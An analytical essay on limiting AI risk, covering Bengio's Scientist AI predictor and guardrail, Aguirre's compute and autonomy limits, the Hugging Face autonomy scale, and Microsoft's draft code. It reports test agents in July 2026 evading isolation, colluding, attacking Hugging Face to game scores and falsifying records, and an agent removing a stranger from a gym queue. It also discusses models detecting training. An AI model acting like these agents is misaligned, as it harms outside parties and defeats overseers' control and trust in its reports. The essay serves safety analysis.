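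AI systems are also improving, which changes what a person can add. Suppose a person checks an AI's answers, corrects half of the wrong ones, and mistakenly changes 5 per cent of the right ones.

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | AI with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right | 15% | 3.5% | 81.5% right |
| 90% right | 5% | 4.5% | 90.5% right |
| 99% right | 0.5% | 4.95% | 94.55% right |

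The person is equally careful in every row but goes from very helpful to harmful, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. To improve the results of the best of the three systems, the person would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200. Similarly, in the off-switch game, a more confident machine had less reason to defer to a person who sometimes erred.

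Dividing the work could postpone this, as long as people do some parts better. Average accuracy is also a poor measure when some errors are much worse than others, as Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out in 2024. For example, an AI might read 10,000 scans and make 100 mistakes, five of them fatal. A doctor then reviews the results, prevents four of the deaths, and orders 150 unnecessary follow-up tests. The number of mistakes rises to 246, but most patients would still want the doctor to review the results.

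## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no goals, 2025 to 2026

When an AI system makes very few mistakes, a person who checks its answers may add more errors than they remove. A second AI could do some of the checking, but only if people could trust its reports about the first. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed a system called Scientist AI for this job. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

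### Predicting an agent and being one

Scientist AI depends on the distinction between predicting an action and wanting to carry it out. A detective, for example, can predict where a burglar will strike next without wanting to rob anyone. An ordinary language model given the start of a fraudster's email may write the rest. Scientist AI would instead estimate, say, a 70 per cent chance that the fraudster will mention a sick relative.

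In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies were pursuing intelligence and agency together, although developers could separate them. An overview on LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero wants AI to have as much intelligence as possible, but little in the way of goals or means to act.

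The system proposed in 2025 had two parts, one to generate theories that explain the data and one to answer questions by giving probabilities based on those theories. Bengio and his co-authors expected it to help scientists with research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people work out how to build more intelligent AI safely.

Bengio and his colleagues traced unwanted goals to two common training methods. Predicting human text teaches a model to imitate people, including their wish to survive. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then rewards answers for their effect on the rater, which can teach the model to flatter. Bengio wanted to build a system without goals, whereas Russell had wanted to build an agent that was unsure of its goal.

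The 2025 paper made its case without equations. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a partly formal argument. They wanted to train a superintelligence that would be very unlikely to develop goals, whereas earlier work on oracles had mostly tried to confine one that might already have them.

### Recording who said what

The first of the design's three stages converts every source into statements that are definitely true or false. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor would estimate whether the product is safe. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can be recorded as the true statement that Bengio said "Hello!". Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and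 proven statements count as facts.

This lets users ask either whether an expert would call the product safe or whether it is actually safe. A chatbot that has learned to imitate people may not clearly distinguish the two questions.

Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data would be claims, so the predictor might never learn to answer factual questions about history or politics. To prevent this, training must always include the truth of a claim among the possible explanations for why somebody made it. If 40 witnesses report that a bridge fell, the simplest explanation is usually that it did, because that one fact accounts for all 40 reports.

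For this reason, Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to generally favour factual explanations, though they present this as an assumption for researchers to test. The assumption seems safest when the witnesses are independent. If all 40 had read the same false news story, that story would explain their reports as well as the truth of their claim would, and the predictor would have to work out from the sources and dates that they had relied on it.

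The paper specifies what this conversion must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. Many cases will be hard to classify. For example, a blood pressure reading in a hospital file could count as a measurement or as a nurse's claim about one. The conversion is supposed to treat most sources as claims, which is cautious but leaves the predictor with fewer facts to learn from.

### From evidence to probabilities

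In the second stage, developers train a neural network to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. This probability depends on a starting probability, called the prior, and on how likely the evidence would be if the statement were true or false.

Suppose the company's product has a 50 per cent chance of being safe before the company makes any claim about it. The company would call a safe product safe 95 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one safe 80 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability that the company would call the product safe in that case, which gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for safe and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for unsafe. The posterior probability that the product is safe is therefore 0.475/(0.475 + 0.4), or about 54 per cent. The company's claim barely changes the probability because the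 company would probably have called an unsafe product safe too. If an independent laboratory that is right 90 per cent of the time also finds the product safe, the posterior rises to about 91 per cent.

Scientist AI would apply the same rule to theories of how the world works, initially treating simpler theories as more probable. Nobody can do that calculation exactly, so the network learns to approximate it. The training objective has a single best solution, where every answer matches the posterior. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power would bring the network closer to that solution and so make it safer. They contrasted this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

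For hard questions, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. People can read these statements as they would a chain of thought, but each one also has a probability, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

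Bengio and his co-authors call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its prior, its evidence and its design, and never on the effects those answers might have. A predictor can be honest in this sense and still be wrong.

### Training that ignores consequences

Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor based on what its answers cause or would cause. For example, such training could penalise a predictor for forecasting an epidemic badly, but not for failing to prevent one.

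This excludes reinforcement learning from human ratings, because the rating is an effect of the answer. It also excludes rewarding an agent for results in the world, such as sales. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions of a predictor by how well each performs in use. They can record what happened after people used a predictor, but they can use those records only as ordinary data for training a later one.

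Ordinary text prediction seems to satisfy the rule, since it uses a fixed dataset. The design still avoids text prediction because it teaches a model to imitate people.

The ban on choosing between versions may be the hardest part for a business to accept. Even a company that had never used reinforcement learning would break the rule if it tried two versions and kept the one its customers preferred, which might well be the more flattering one.

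Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically, as a requirement that the predictor treat equally likely futures alike. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor steering the number to 10 would forecast a rise whenever the number was below 10. But positions 4 and −4 are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that favours a rise at 4 must favour a fall equally strongly at −4. It therefore can't push the number towards 10 from both positions.

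It could still push the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the definition doesn't rule out all steering. The paper also applies the requirement only to the training process. The finished predictor will make some lopsided errors however carefully people train it.

### The guardrail

In the third stage, ordinary software decides whether to release each answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released, and for the probability if it is withheld. It then compares the two using log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p.

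Suppose the probability of harm is 0.02 if the system releases the answer and 0.01 if it withholds it. The log-odds are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, so releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by about 0.70. If the threshold is 0.5, the system withholds the answer. The table applies the same threshold to other cases.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Excess log-odds | Decision |
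|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.41 | Release |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

The rule blocks an answer that adds a hundredth of a percentage point to a tiny risk, but allows one that adds ten points to a large risk. That may suit catastrophes, which should be very unlikely to begin with. For everyday harms, a designer would probably also want to limit the added probability.

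Small increases can also accumulate. If ten answers each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm and their effects add up, the total increase of 4 takes a 1 per cent chance of harm to about 36 per cent, even though each answer would pass. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge this and suggest a fixed risk budget for the whole series of answers.

The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is usually reasonable, but not when a doctor has an urgent question about an overdose. The paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

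### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

The safety theorem is about a predictor that might go wrong during training, before it gets close to the posterior. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit. In words, the theorem is:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

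If all the predictors that could exist before training are sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the posterior, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion instead, the theorem would allow any probability up to 100 per cent.

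The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that C exists, and the remaining step is to average over the bands. The theorem's importance depends on whether C and R are small. The paper gives arguments that they are, but no proofs or measurements.

The argument about R concerns harms that no single mistake could cause. For example, a predictor acting as a guardrail for a mental health chatbot might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 in all, to do them severe harm. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

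The argument about C is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to have some feature that it does reward.

I find the argument about C more convincing than the one about R. The paper notes that the theorem holds even if the mistakes aren't independent, but the tiny number is correct only if they are, and mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in 100 had learned that flattering a distressed person is harmless, it might approve all 10,000 bad replies, and the share would be 1 in 100. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training language models on flawed code changed their answers on unrelated subjects. Those models had first learned to imitate people of all kinds, including malicious ones, which Scientist AI is designed not to do. But the experiments still show that one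 simple change can produce many coordinated errors.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are could fail if harmful errors lie in directions along which networks vary easily. They suggest searching predictors of similar accuracy for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

They also offer a simpler argument for anyone who doubts the theorem. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, and it will then be as safe as the posterior. The argument assumes only that the predictor becomes accurate and that a guardrail based on the true posterior would be good enough. It does not apply to a predictor that is not yet close to the posterior.

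### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers one danger, a predictor that develops harmful goals of its own. Bengio and his co-authors say that it does not cover:

- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm
- honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power
- hazards that the evidence doesn't reveal, since the theorem measures risk by the posterior and not by what is really true
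- a prior or a set of data that somebody has rigged to produce harmful predictions
- hostile questions, including text with hidden instructions
- agents that people build on top of the predictor
- several predictors that interact with one another.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions several of these limits and calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions. But its claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety goes too far. A more accurate predictor may be less likely to deceive its users, but it would also give better advice to a user who wanted to make a weapon.

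### Forecasts that change what happens

One objection is that predictions affect the world. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing if the published forecast is low, and a 90 per cent chance if it is high, because customers panic and withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent would both be correct. Accuracy alone can't determine which to publish, so a predictor with a hidden preference could publish the one that made its preferred outcome more likely, without being wrong.

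Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor should estimate the effects of publishing each possible forecast. The surrounding software should then choose among the forecasts that are consistent with their own effects, using a written rule that people can inspect. The rule might be to publish the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast is consistent, the software publishes one that comes close. Training never uses the effects of the choice to adjust the predictor.

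The 2025 paper had suggested asking instead what would happen in an imagined world where Scientist AI did not exist or had no influence. That removes the incentive to steer events, but the forecast could be badly wrong once real people read it. The newer answer is better for users, though it means that the system as a whole does steer events, since publishing the low forecast may keep the bank from failing. It does so by following a rule that someone wrote down.

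### Goals that arise inside the predictor

A network that learns to predict well might develop something like a goal, even though nobody rewarded it for having one. It could then answer truthfully except where a false answer would serve that goal. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it represents as true "eliciting latent knowledge".

Part of the reply is that the system has to reason through statements people can read. If a hidden plan affected its answers, either the plan would appear in those statements or the stated probabilities would become inconsistent with each other, which training penalises. A predictor could avoid both only by making coordinated errors of the kind that the theorem is meant to show are rare.

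Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network may contain information that it can't express in words. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. This would be useful in a guardrail that blocked an action when the system answered "I don't know", but much less useful in one that treated the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

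A related worry is that the predictor might infer that a malicious agent exists, for instance one that had planted much of its training data. According to the paper, this inference would not turn the predictor into such an agent. The predictor would predict more harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

### Cost and competition

Scientist AI would have to be good enough for people to use. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could in principle match a language model with the same architecture, data and computing power, because labelling text by its source removes no information. They haven't tested this.

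Testing the full design would also require LawZero to train its own model, because the design rules out starting from an existing language model. Robert Wiblin, who summarised an interview with Bengio, notes that training at full scale would be costly, although the main changes are to the training objective and the data format. LawZero could first adapt existing models to see whether the method makes them more honest, but those models would not meet the conditions of the safety argument.

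A guardrail faces less competition than a complete replacement for agents, because companies can add it to agents they already use. 80,000 Hours, which conducted the interview, describes the guardrail as a stopgap. It would still slow the agent down, because each action needs two estimates of harm. If each estimate averages over ten sets of explanatory statements, the predictor must evaluate 20 sets per action. A bank might accept that delay for payments, but few people would want it for every web search.

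The predictor must also understand what the agent is doing. If agents improve faster than LawZero's predictor, it will have to judge plans it can't understand, as human supervisors already do.

### Turning the predictor back into an agent

It takes only a short program to make an agent out of a good predictor:

1. Generate many possible plans.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each plan is to achieve the goal.
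3. Discard the plans that the guardrail rejects.
4. Carry out the best of the rest, observe the result and start again.

Karnofsky's tool would have stopped after the second step and shown the plans to a person. Bengio accepts that people will want the later steps too, and suggests keeping the goal and the safety rules in the surrounding software, where people can read them. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the software compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

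That design is an improvement on an agent whose goals are hidden in its weights, but the safety theorem does not carry over to it. The theorem relies on the predictor's errors being unlikely to line up by accident. A planner searches through many plans and keeps those that pass the guardrail, so it can find the errors and line them up. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and the planner considers 10,000 harmful plans, about ten will get through. One of those may look like the best way to achieve the goal.

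The definition of harm also matters more for an agent. Lu and Bengio report that an Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the front of the queue. The user had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it. A guardrail that checked only for injuries and large financial losses would have allowed this.

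Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say their own argument doesn't need a perfect definition, because the predictor doesn't search for loopholes as a capable planner might.

Developers would also be tempted to improve the agent by training its predictor on how well the agent's actions turned out. The paper warns that this would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove, because training would reward the predictor for making its favoured plans look safe.

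### LawZero's work up to December 2026

LawZero had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI by late 2026. It plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November. The first is meant to be a guardrail that estimates the risk that another company's AI, such as Claude or Gemini, is about to cause harm, and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

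In one experiment that LawZero has published, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off some of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

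Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network in this way during training, so a model might be able to use the effect to detect that it is being trained. It could then behave differently in training and in use. The experiment does not show that any model does this, and it did not test Scientist AI. But it gives some support to LawZero's view that people should not rely only on how a model behaves during training or testing.

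Funding for larger experiments has begun to arrive. Be Giant reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). That should pay for a serious test of whether a predictor trained in this way is as accurate as a language model of similar size, and whether its estimates of harm are good enough to be used to stop an agent in time.

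## Limits on autonomy and generality, 2025 to 2026

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, thinks the worst dangers come from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes that developers build systems with one or two of these properties, but not all three until they can guarantee that the combination is safe. This rule would permit Scientist AI, which would know about almost every subject but leave acting to others.

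### Two properties out of three

Aguirre uses "intelligence" to mean capability. Self-driving cars lack generality, and AlphaFold lacks both generality and autonomy. GPT-4 could discuss nearly anything, but not at an expert's level, and it mostly responded only when asked. Each missing property gives people some protection. They can ignore the advice of a system that doesn't act, a narrow system can't make plans outside its field, and people can usually spot a less capable system's mistakes.

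People have all three properties, and Aguirre argues that a machine with all three could replace people entirely. He proposes that governments regulate AI systems according to how many of the properties they have. In the table, a safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirements | No requirements |
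| Strong in one | No requirements | Perhaps a safety case, depending on its use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Above a limit on computing power | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Aguirre concedes that the properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing one very far tends to increase the others. He also counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. This is a sensible precaution, since adding a scaffold to a chatbot takes little work. But today's leading language models already run as agents for hours, so by his test they probably belong in the fourth row even when a company offers them only through a chat window. His plan began as a proposal to leave something unbuilt, but it would now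 also restrict products that people use every day.

Counting properties also misses some dangers. Aguirre himself says that an expert virology system should face stricter rules than the table suggests, even if it is narrow and passive.

### A ceiling on computing power

Because the three properties are hard to measure, Aguirre also wants limits on computation, which is easier to measure. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. He would initially limit the computation that goes into a system to 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the estimate for training GPT-4, and the speed at which it runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster of chips running at that speed would reach the training limit in about 116 days. If a large model generates training data for a small one, the large model's training counts towards the small one's total.

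The speed limit exists because a system that thinks hundreds of times faster than people would be hard to supervise. Aguirre estimated that OpenAI's o3 needed around 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve certain puzzles as quickly as a person does. Under the limit, a model like o3 could therefore solve such puzzles at human speed, but no faster.

He thinks governments could enforce these limits because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Each chip could hold a secret cryptographic key and connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a set amount of work until a regulator renewed its licence. A regulator could also check a chip's location. A chip that responds to a signed message within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres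 in that time and the signal has to make a round trip.

Aguirre sketches how the limits might come into force:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any training run that would exceed the limit, and urges other countries to do the same.
2. Within about a year, companies have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and large clusters work only with regular permission from a remote regulator.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.
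4. Chips report to that agency directly. It can lower the limits as software improves, or raise them if developers can prove that larger systems are safe.

The agency would probably have to lower the computing limits often. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model three years later with about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the agency would have to cut the limit about 16-fold to keep capability where it was. Cheaper chips would also bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules. Aguirre accepts both points, and says the plan would gain valuable time even as controlling AI became harder.

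Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would owe compensation for harm even if they had been careful. The ordinary rules would still apply to developers of weak, narrow or passive systems. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose an agent would earn $100 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the agent should not be built. But a firm worth $50 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $50 million and it would still expect to profit from releasing the agent. Aguirre would therefore also make executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and bring in regulation.

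### Five levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) based their proposed limit on autonomy alone. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Their scale ranks systems by how much the model determines which steps a program takes. The examples here are hypothetical and involve an assistant that handles a firm's email.

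| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Drafts a reply, which the program displays |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | Sends a message to "orders" or "complaints" |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Searches the calendar for a free Tuesday |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Keeps writing to people until it has arranged a meeting |
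| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program for a job its developers never foresaw |

Mitchell and colleagues gathered product descriptions, industry surveys, news and research about agents, and sorted the material under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then examined how each value is affected as a system moves up the autonomy scale. At the lowest level, a factual error results in one incorrect sentence. A model that chooses tools may choose the wrong one because of such an error, and a multi-step agent may base all its later steps on it. If an agent makes a serious error on 1 per cent of its steps and nobody catches any, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent after ten steps and 63 per cent after 100.

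Security changes most at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code and can create a breach that its developers never considered. At the four lower levels, developers determine what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block messages to outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

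They concede that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful, more efficient and better suited to its user. An agent could, for example, help a blind person navigate a crowded staircase, defuse a bomb, or treat customers more evenly than a tired employee would. But they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, and conclude that agents with some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

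The argument that risk rises with autonomy convincingly describes what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often things go wrong or how much people gain from the added autonomy. The highest level of autonomy is also hard to identify. The paper's table defines it as creating and running new code, which coding agents do routinely. Elsewhere the paper adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sealed test environment. Whether an agent is fully autonomous then depends on whether the environment contains it, and its developers may find out only when containment fails.

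### Agents with a credit card

Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that make purchases on their own because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Companies have since released such agents. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for its higher-paying customers in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user has connected, and can start doing so unprompted. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by CNA in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

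These are at least multi-step agents on the Mitchell scale, and they are also general. Their popularity matches what Branwen predicted in his argument from competition, and it partly answers Suleyman's question about what kind of AI the world wants. But the number of accounts doesn't show how much authority people give their agents, and customers weigh only their own convenience and risk, not the effects on people who never signed up, such as the person who lost a place in the queue for an Australian gym class.

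### The July 2026 break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face.

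A mistake in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and this search led to the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test calculated scores, rather than to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but most of those active on the board at the time joined in. At least one judged the plan malicious and refused.

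The agents also organised themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs, and some recipients passed on parts of theirs. Other agents took part in experiments that risked their own scores, because the results would help the group. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records that METR examined, always on a small scale.

This is the most important evidence so far against high autonomy. The agents ran on general models, and giving them a narrow assignment did not keep their behaviour narrow. OpenAI isolated the agents to limit what they could do, but the isolation failed. The agents also achieved things together that none could have managed alone, so a scale that rates one agent at a time understates what a large group can do.

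The incident does not show that autonomy alone causes attacks. OpenAI did not run a comparison in which similar agents had to ask permission. The test rewarded hacking, some of its tasks could not be done honestly, and OpenAI described one of the models involved as highly persistent. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the agents on the message board were at most 6 per cent of the total. A Dot ordering groceries is in a very different position, so nobody can estimate from these figures how often consumer agents will misbehave. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the evidence does not suggest that they sought power or their own survival. This is worrying in a different way, because developers train nearly all agents to pass tests.

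Training may turn out to be the main cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it. For METR's own, shorter inquiry, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long records. They could say something about motives only because the agents under investigation had written down their reasoning in words.

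One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Under Aguirre's strict liability, a victim would have to prove only that the agents did the damage, not that the safeguards were poor.

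### Humanist superintelligence and Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft is the largest company to have said publicly that it would limit the autonomy and generality of its AI. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, systems that solve particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific". He told the news site Semafor that such a system must not have total autonomy, improve itself or set its own goals (*Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*). Suleyman wants to build superintelligence one domain at a time, whereas Aguirre would ban it by law for now. Suleyman relies mostly on his own company's restraint, though he wrote that companies and governments would have to coordinate.

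On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reported that Microsoft predicts in the draft that AI will surpass people at most tasks within the next decade. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, so a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

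Some of its prohibitions are absolute, and neither users nor the businesses that deploy a model can lift them. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists these among them:

- carrying out or assisting a cyberattack
- helping with weapons of mass destruction
- producing malicious deepfakes
- deceiving people or colluding with other systems to escape oversight
- resisting correction or shutdown.

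Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model also may not widen its own goals, and any agent it delegates work to must accept limits at least as strict. The model must communicate in ways people can understand, and a breach of the code counts as a failure whatever else the model achieved, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

Microsoft justified its haste by pointing to recent hacking campaigns by AI agents, and the July agents would have violated much of the draft. But those agents had already recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment. They had no reason to put the assignment's limits ahead of the score. Microsoft's rule that a breach counts as failure would give agents one if training enforced it and the people scoring the results could detect breaches. Breaches are harder to detect when agents falsify their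 own records.

The ban on cyberattacks also has a drawback. Gibson reports that it covers code for exploiting software flaws, which security staff write too, to test their own systems.

The draft has not yet affected any model. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was giving the public six weeks to comment and was not using the principles in training. The company promised a revised version towards the end of 2026 that would guide its models from 2027, but it does not appear to have published one by early December.

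Most of these rules restrict conduct and autonomy. They do little to limit generality, and Microsoft's products suggest why. The website that carries Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises five of the company's models. Three are specialised, for transcribing speech, generating speech and making images. The fourth is an agentic model for programmers. The fifth, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model with a very general purpose, solving "the complex problems that matter most". None is specific to medicine or clean energy, two of the three uses that Suleyman highlighted. His medical example, MAI-DxO, ran on a general model from OpenAI. The third use was an AI companion to help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, which would probably have to be general.

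This suggests that a company finds it easier to limit what its models may do than how many subjects they can handle. It doesn't break a promise, because Suleyman wrote only that his systems would tend towards the specific.

### If rivals build it anyway

Limits adopted by one company or country don't bind the others. Aguirre replies that the race to build superintelligence rests on a misunderstanding, since an uncontrollable system would take power away from whoever built it. He therefore thinks the United States and China could each decide out of self-interest not to build superintelligence, then agree on inspections to reassure each other.

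That reply depends on how likely a government thinks it is to lose control of the system, and on whether it expects a rival to build the system anyway. Suppose it values winning the race at 10, losing control of the winning system at −100, and a world in which nobody builds it at 0. If q is the chance of losing control, building is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, which is positive only when q is below about 9 per cent. A government that accepts Aguirre's view of the danger should therefore hold back, but one that puts q at 5 per cent should build. If the government expects a rival to build the system whatever it does, holding back no longer prevents the disaster, and the case for racing is stronger at any value of q. Aguirre therefore needs both to persuade governments of the danger and to have inspections that assure them their rivals are holding back.

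Aguirre's reply is also weaker for agents that fall short of superintelligence. Dots and Muse have not taken power from OpenAI or Meta. They attract customers, and a company that declined to make such an agent would lose some of those customers well before his warning applied.

Limits on computing power are the easiest to verify, because inspectors can count chips and computation. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as Aguirre admits. Limits on autonomy are harder to verify, since a data centre's electricity use doesn't show whether the agents running there ask permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods of checking that agents stay within their limits, which implies that good ones don't yet exist.

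The remaining drawback is losing whatever the forbidden systems would have achieved. Aguirre believes people would lose surprisingly little, because scientists with good tools could make most of the same discoveries. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did, so models like it would fit easily under his limits. In law, medicine and programming, however, the best specialised systems tend to rely on general models, so limits on general models would affect them too.

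He grants that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that the delay is justified because humanity can still build AGI later if it waits, but may not be able to undo a disaster if it rushes, and almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits eventually. This is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but it offers little to people dying of diseases that AGI might have cured in time, and a great many of them would die during a ten-year delay.

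### Reforming institutions instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and defending the status quo. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

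If they are right, the case for forbidding whole classes of AI is weaker, because there is more time to see what goes wrong and respond. Resilience also protects against systems that no agreement covers. A platform secured against hostile agents is safer whether those agents come from OpenAI, a criminal or a foreign government, whereas a limit on AI development protects it only from developers who comply.

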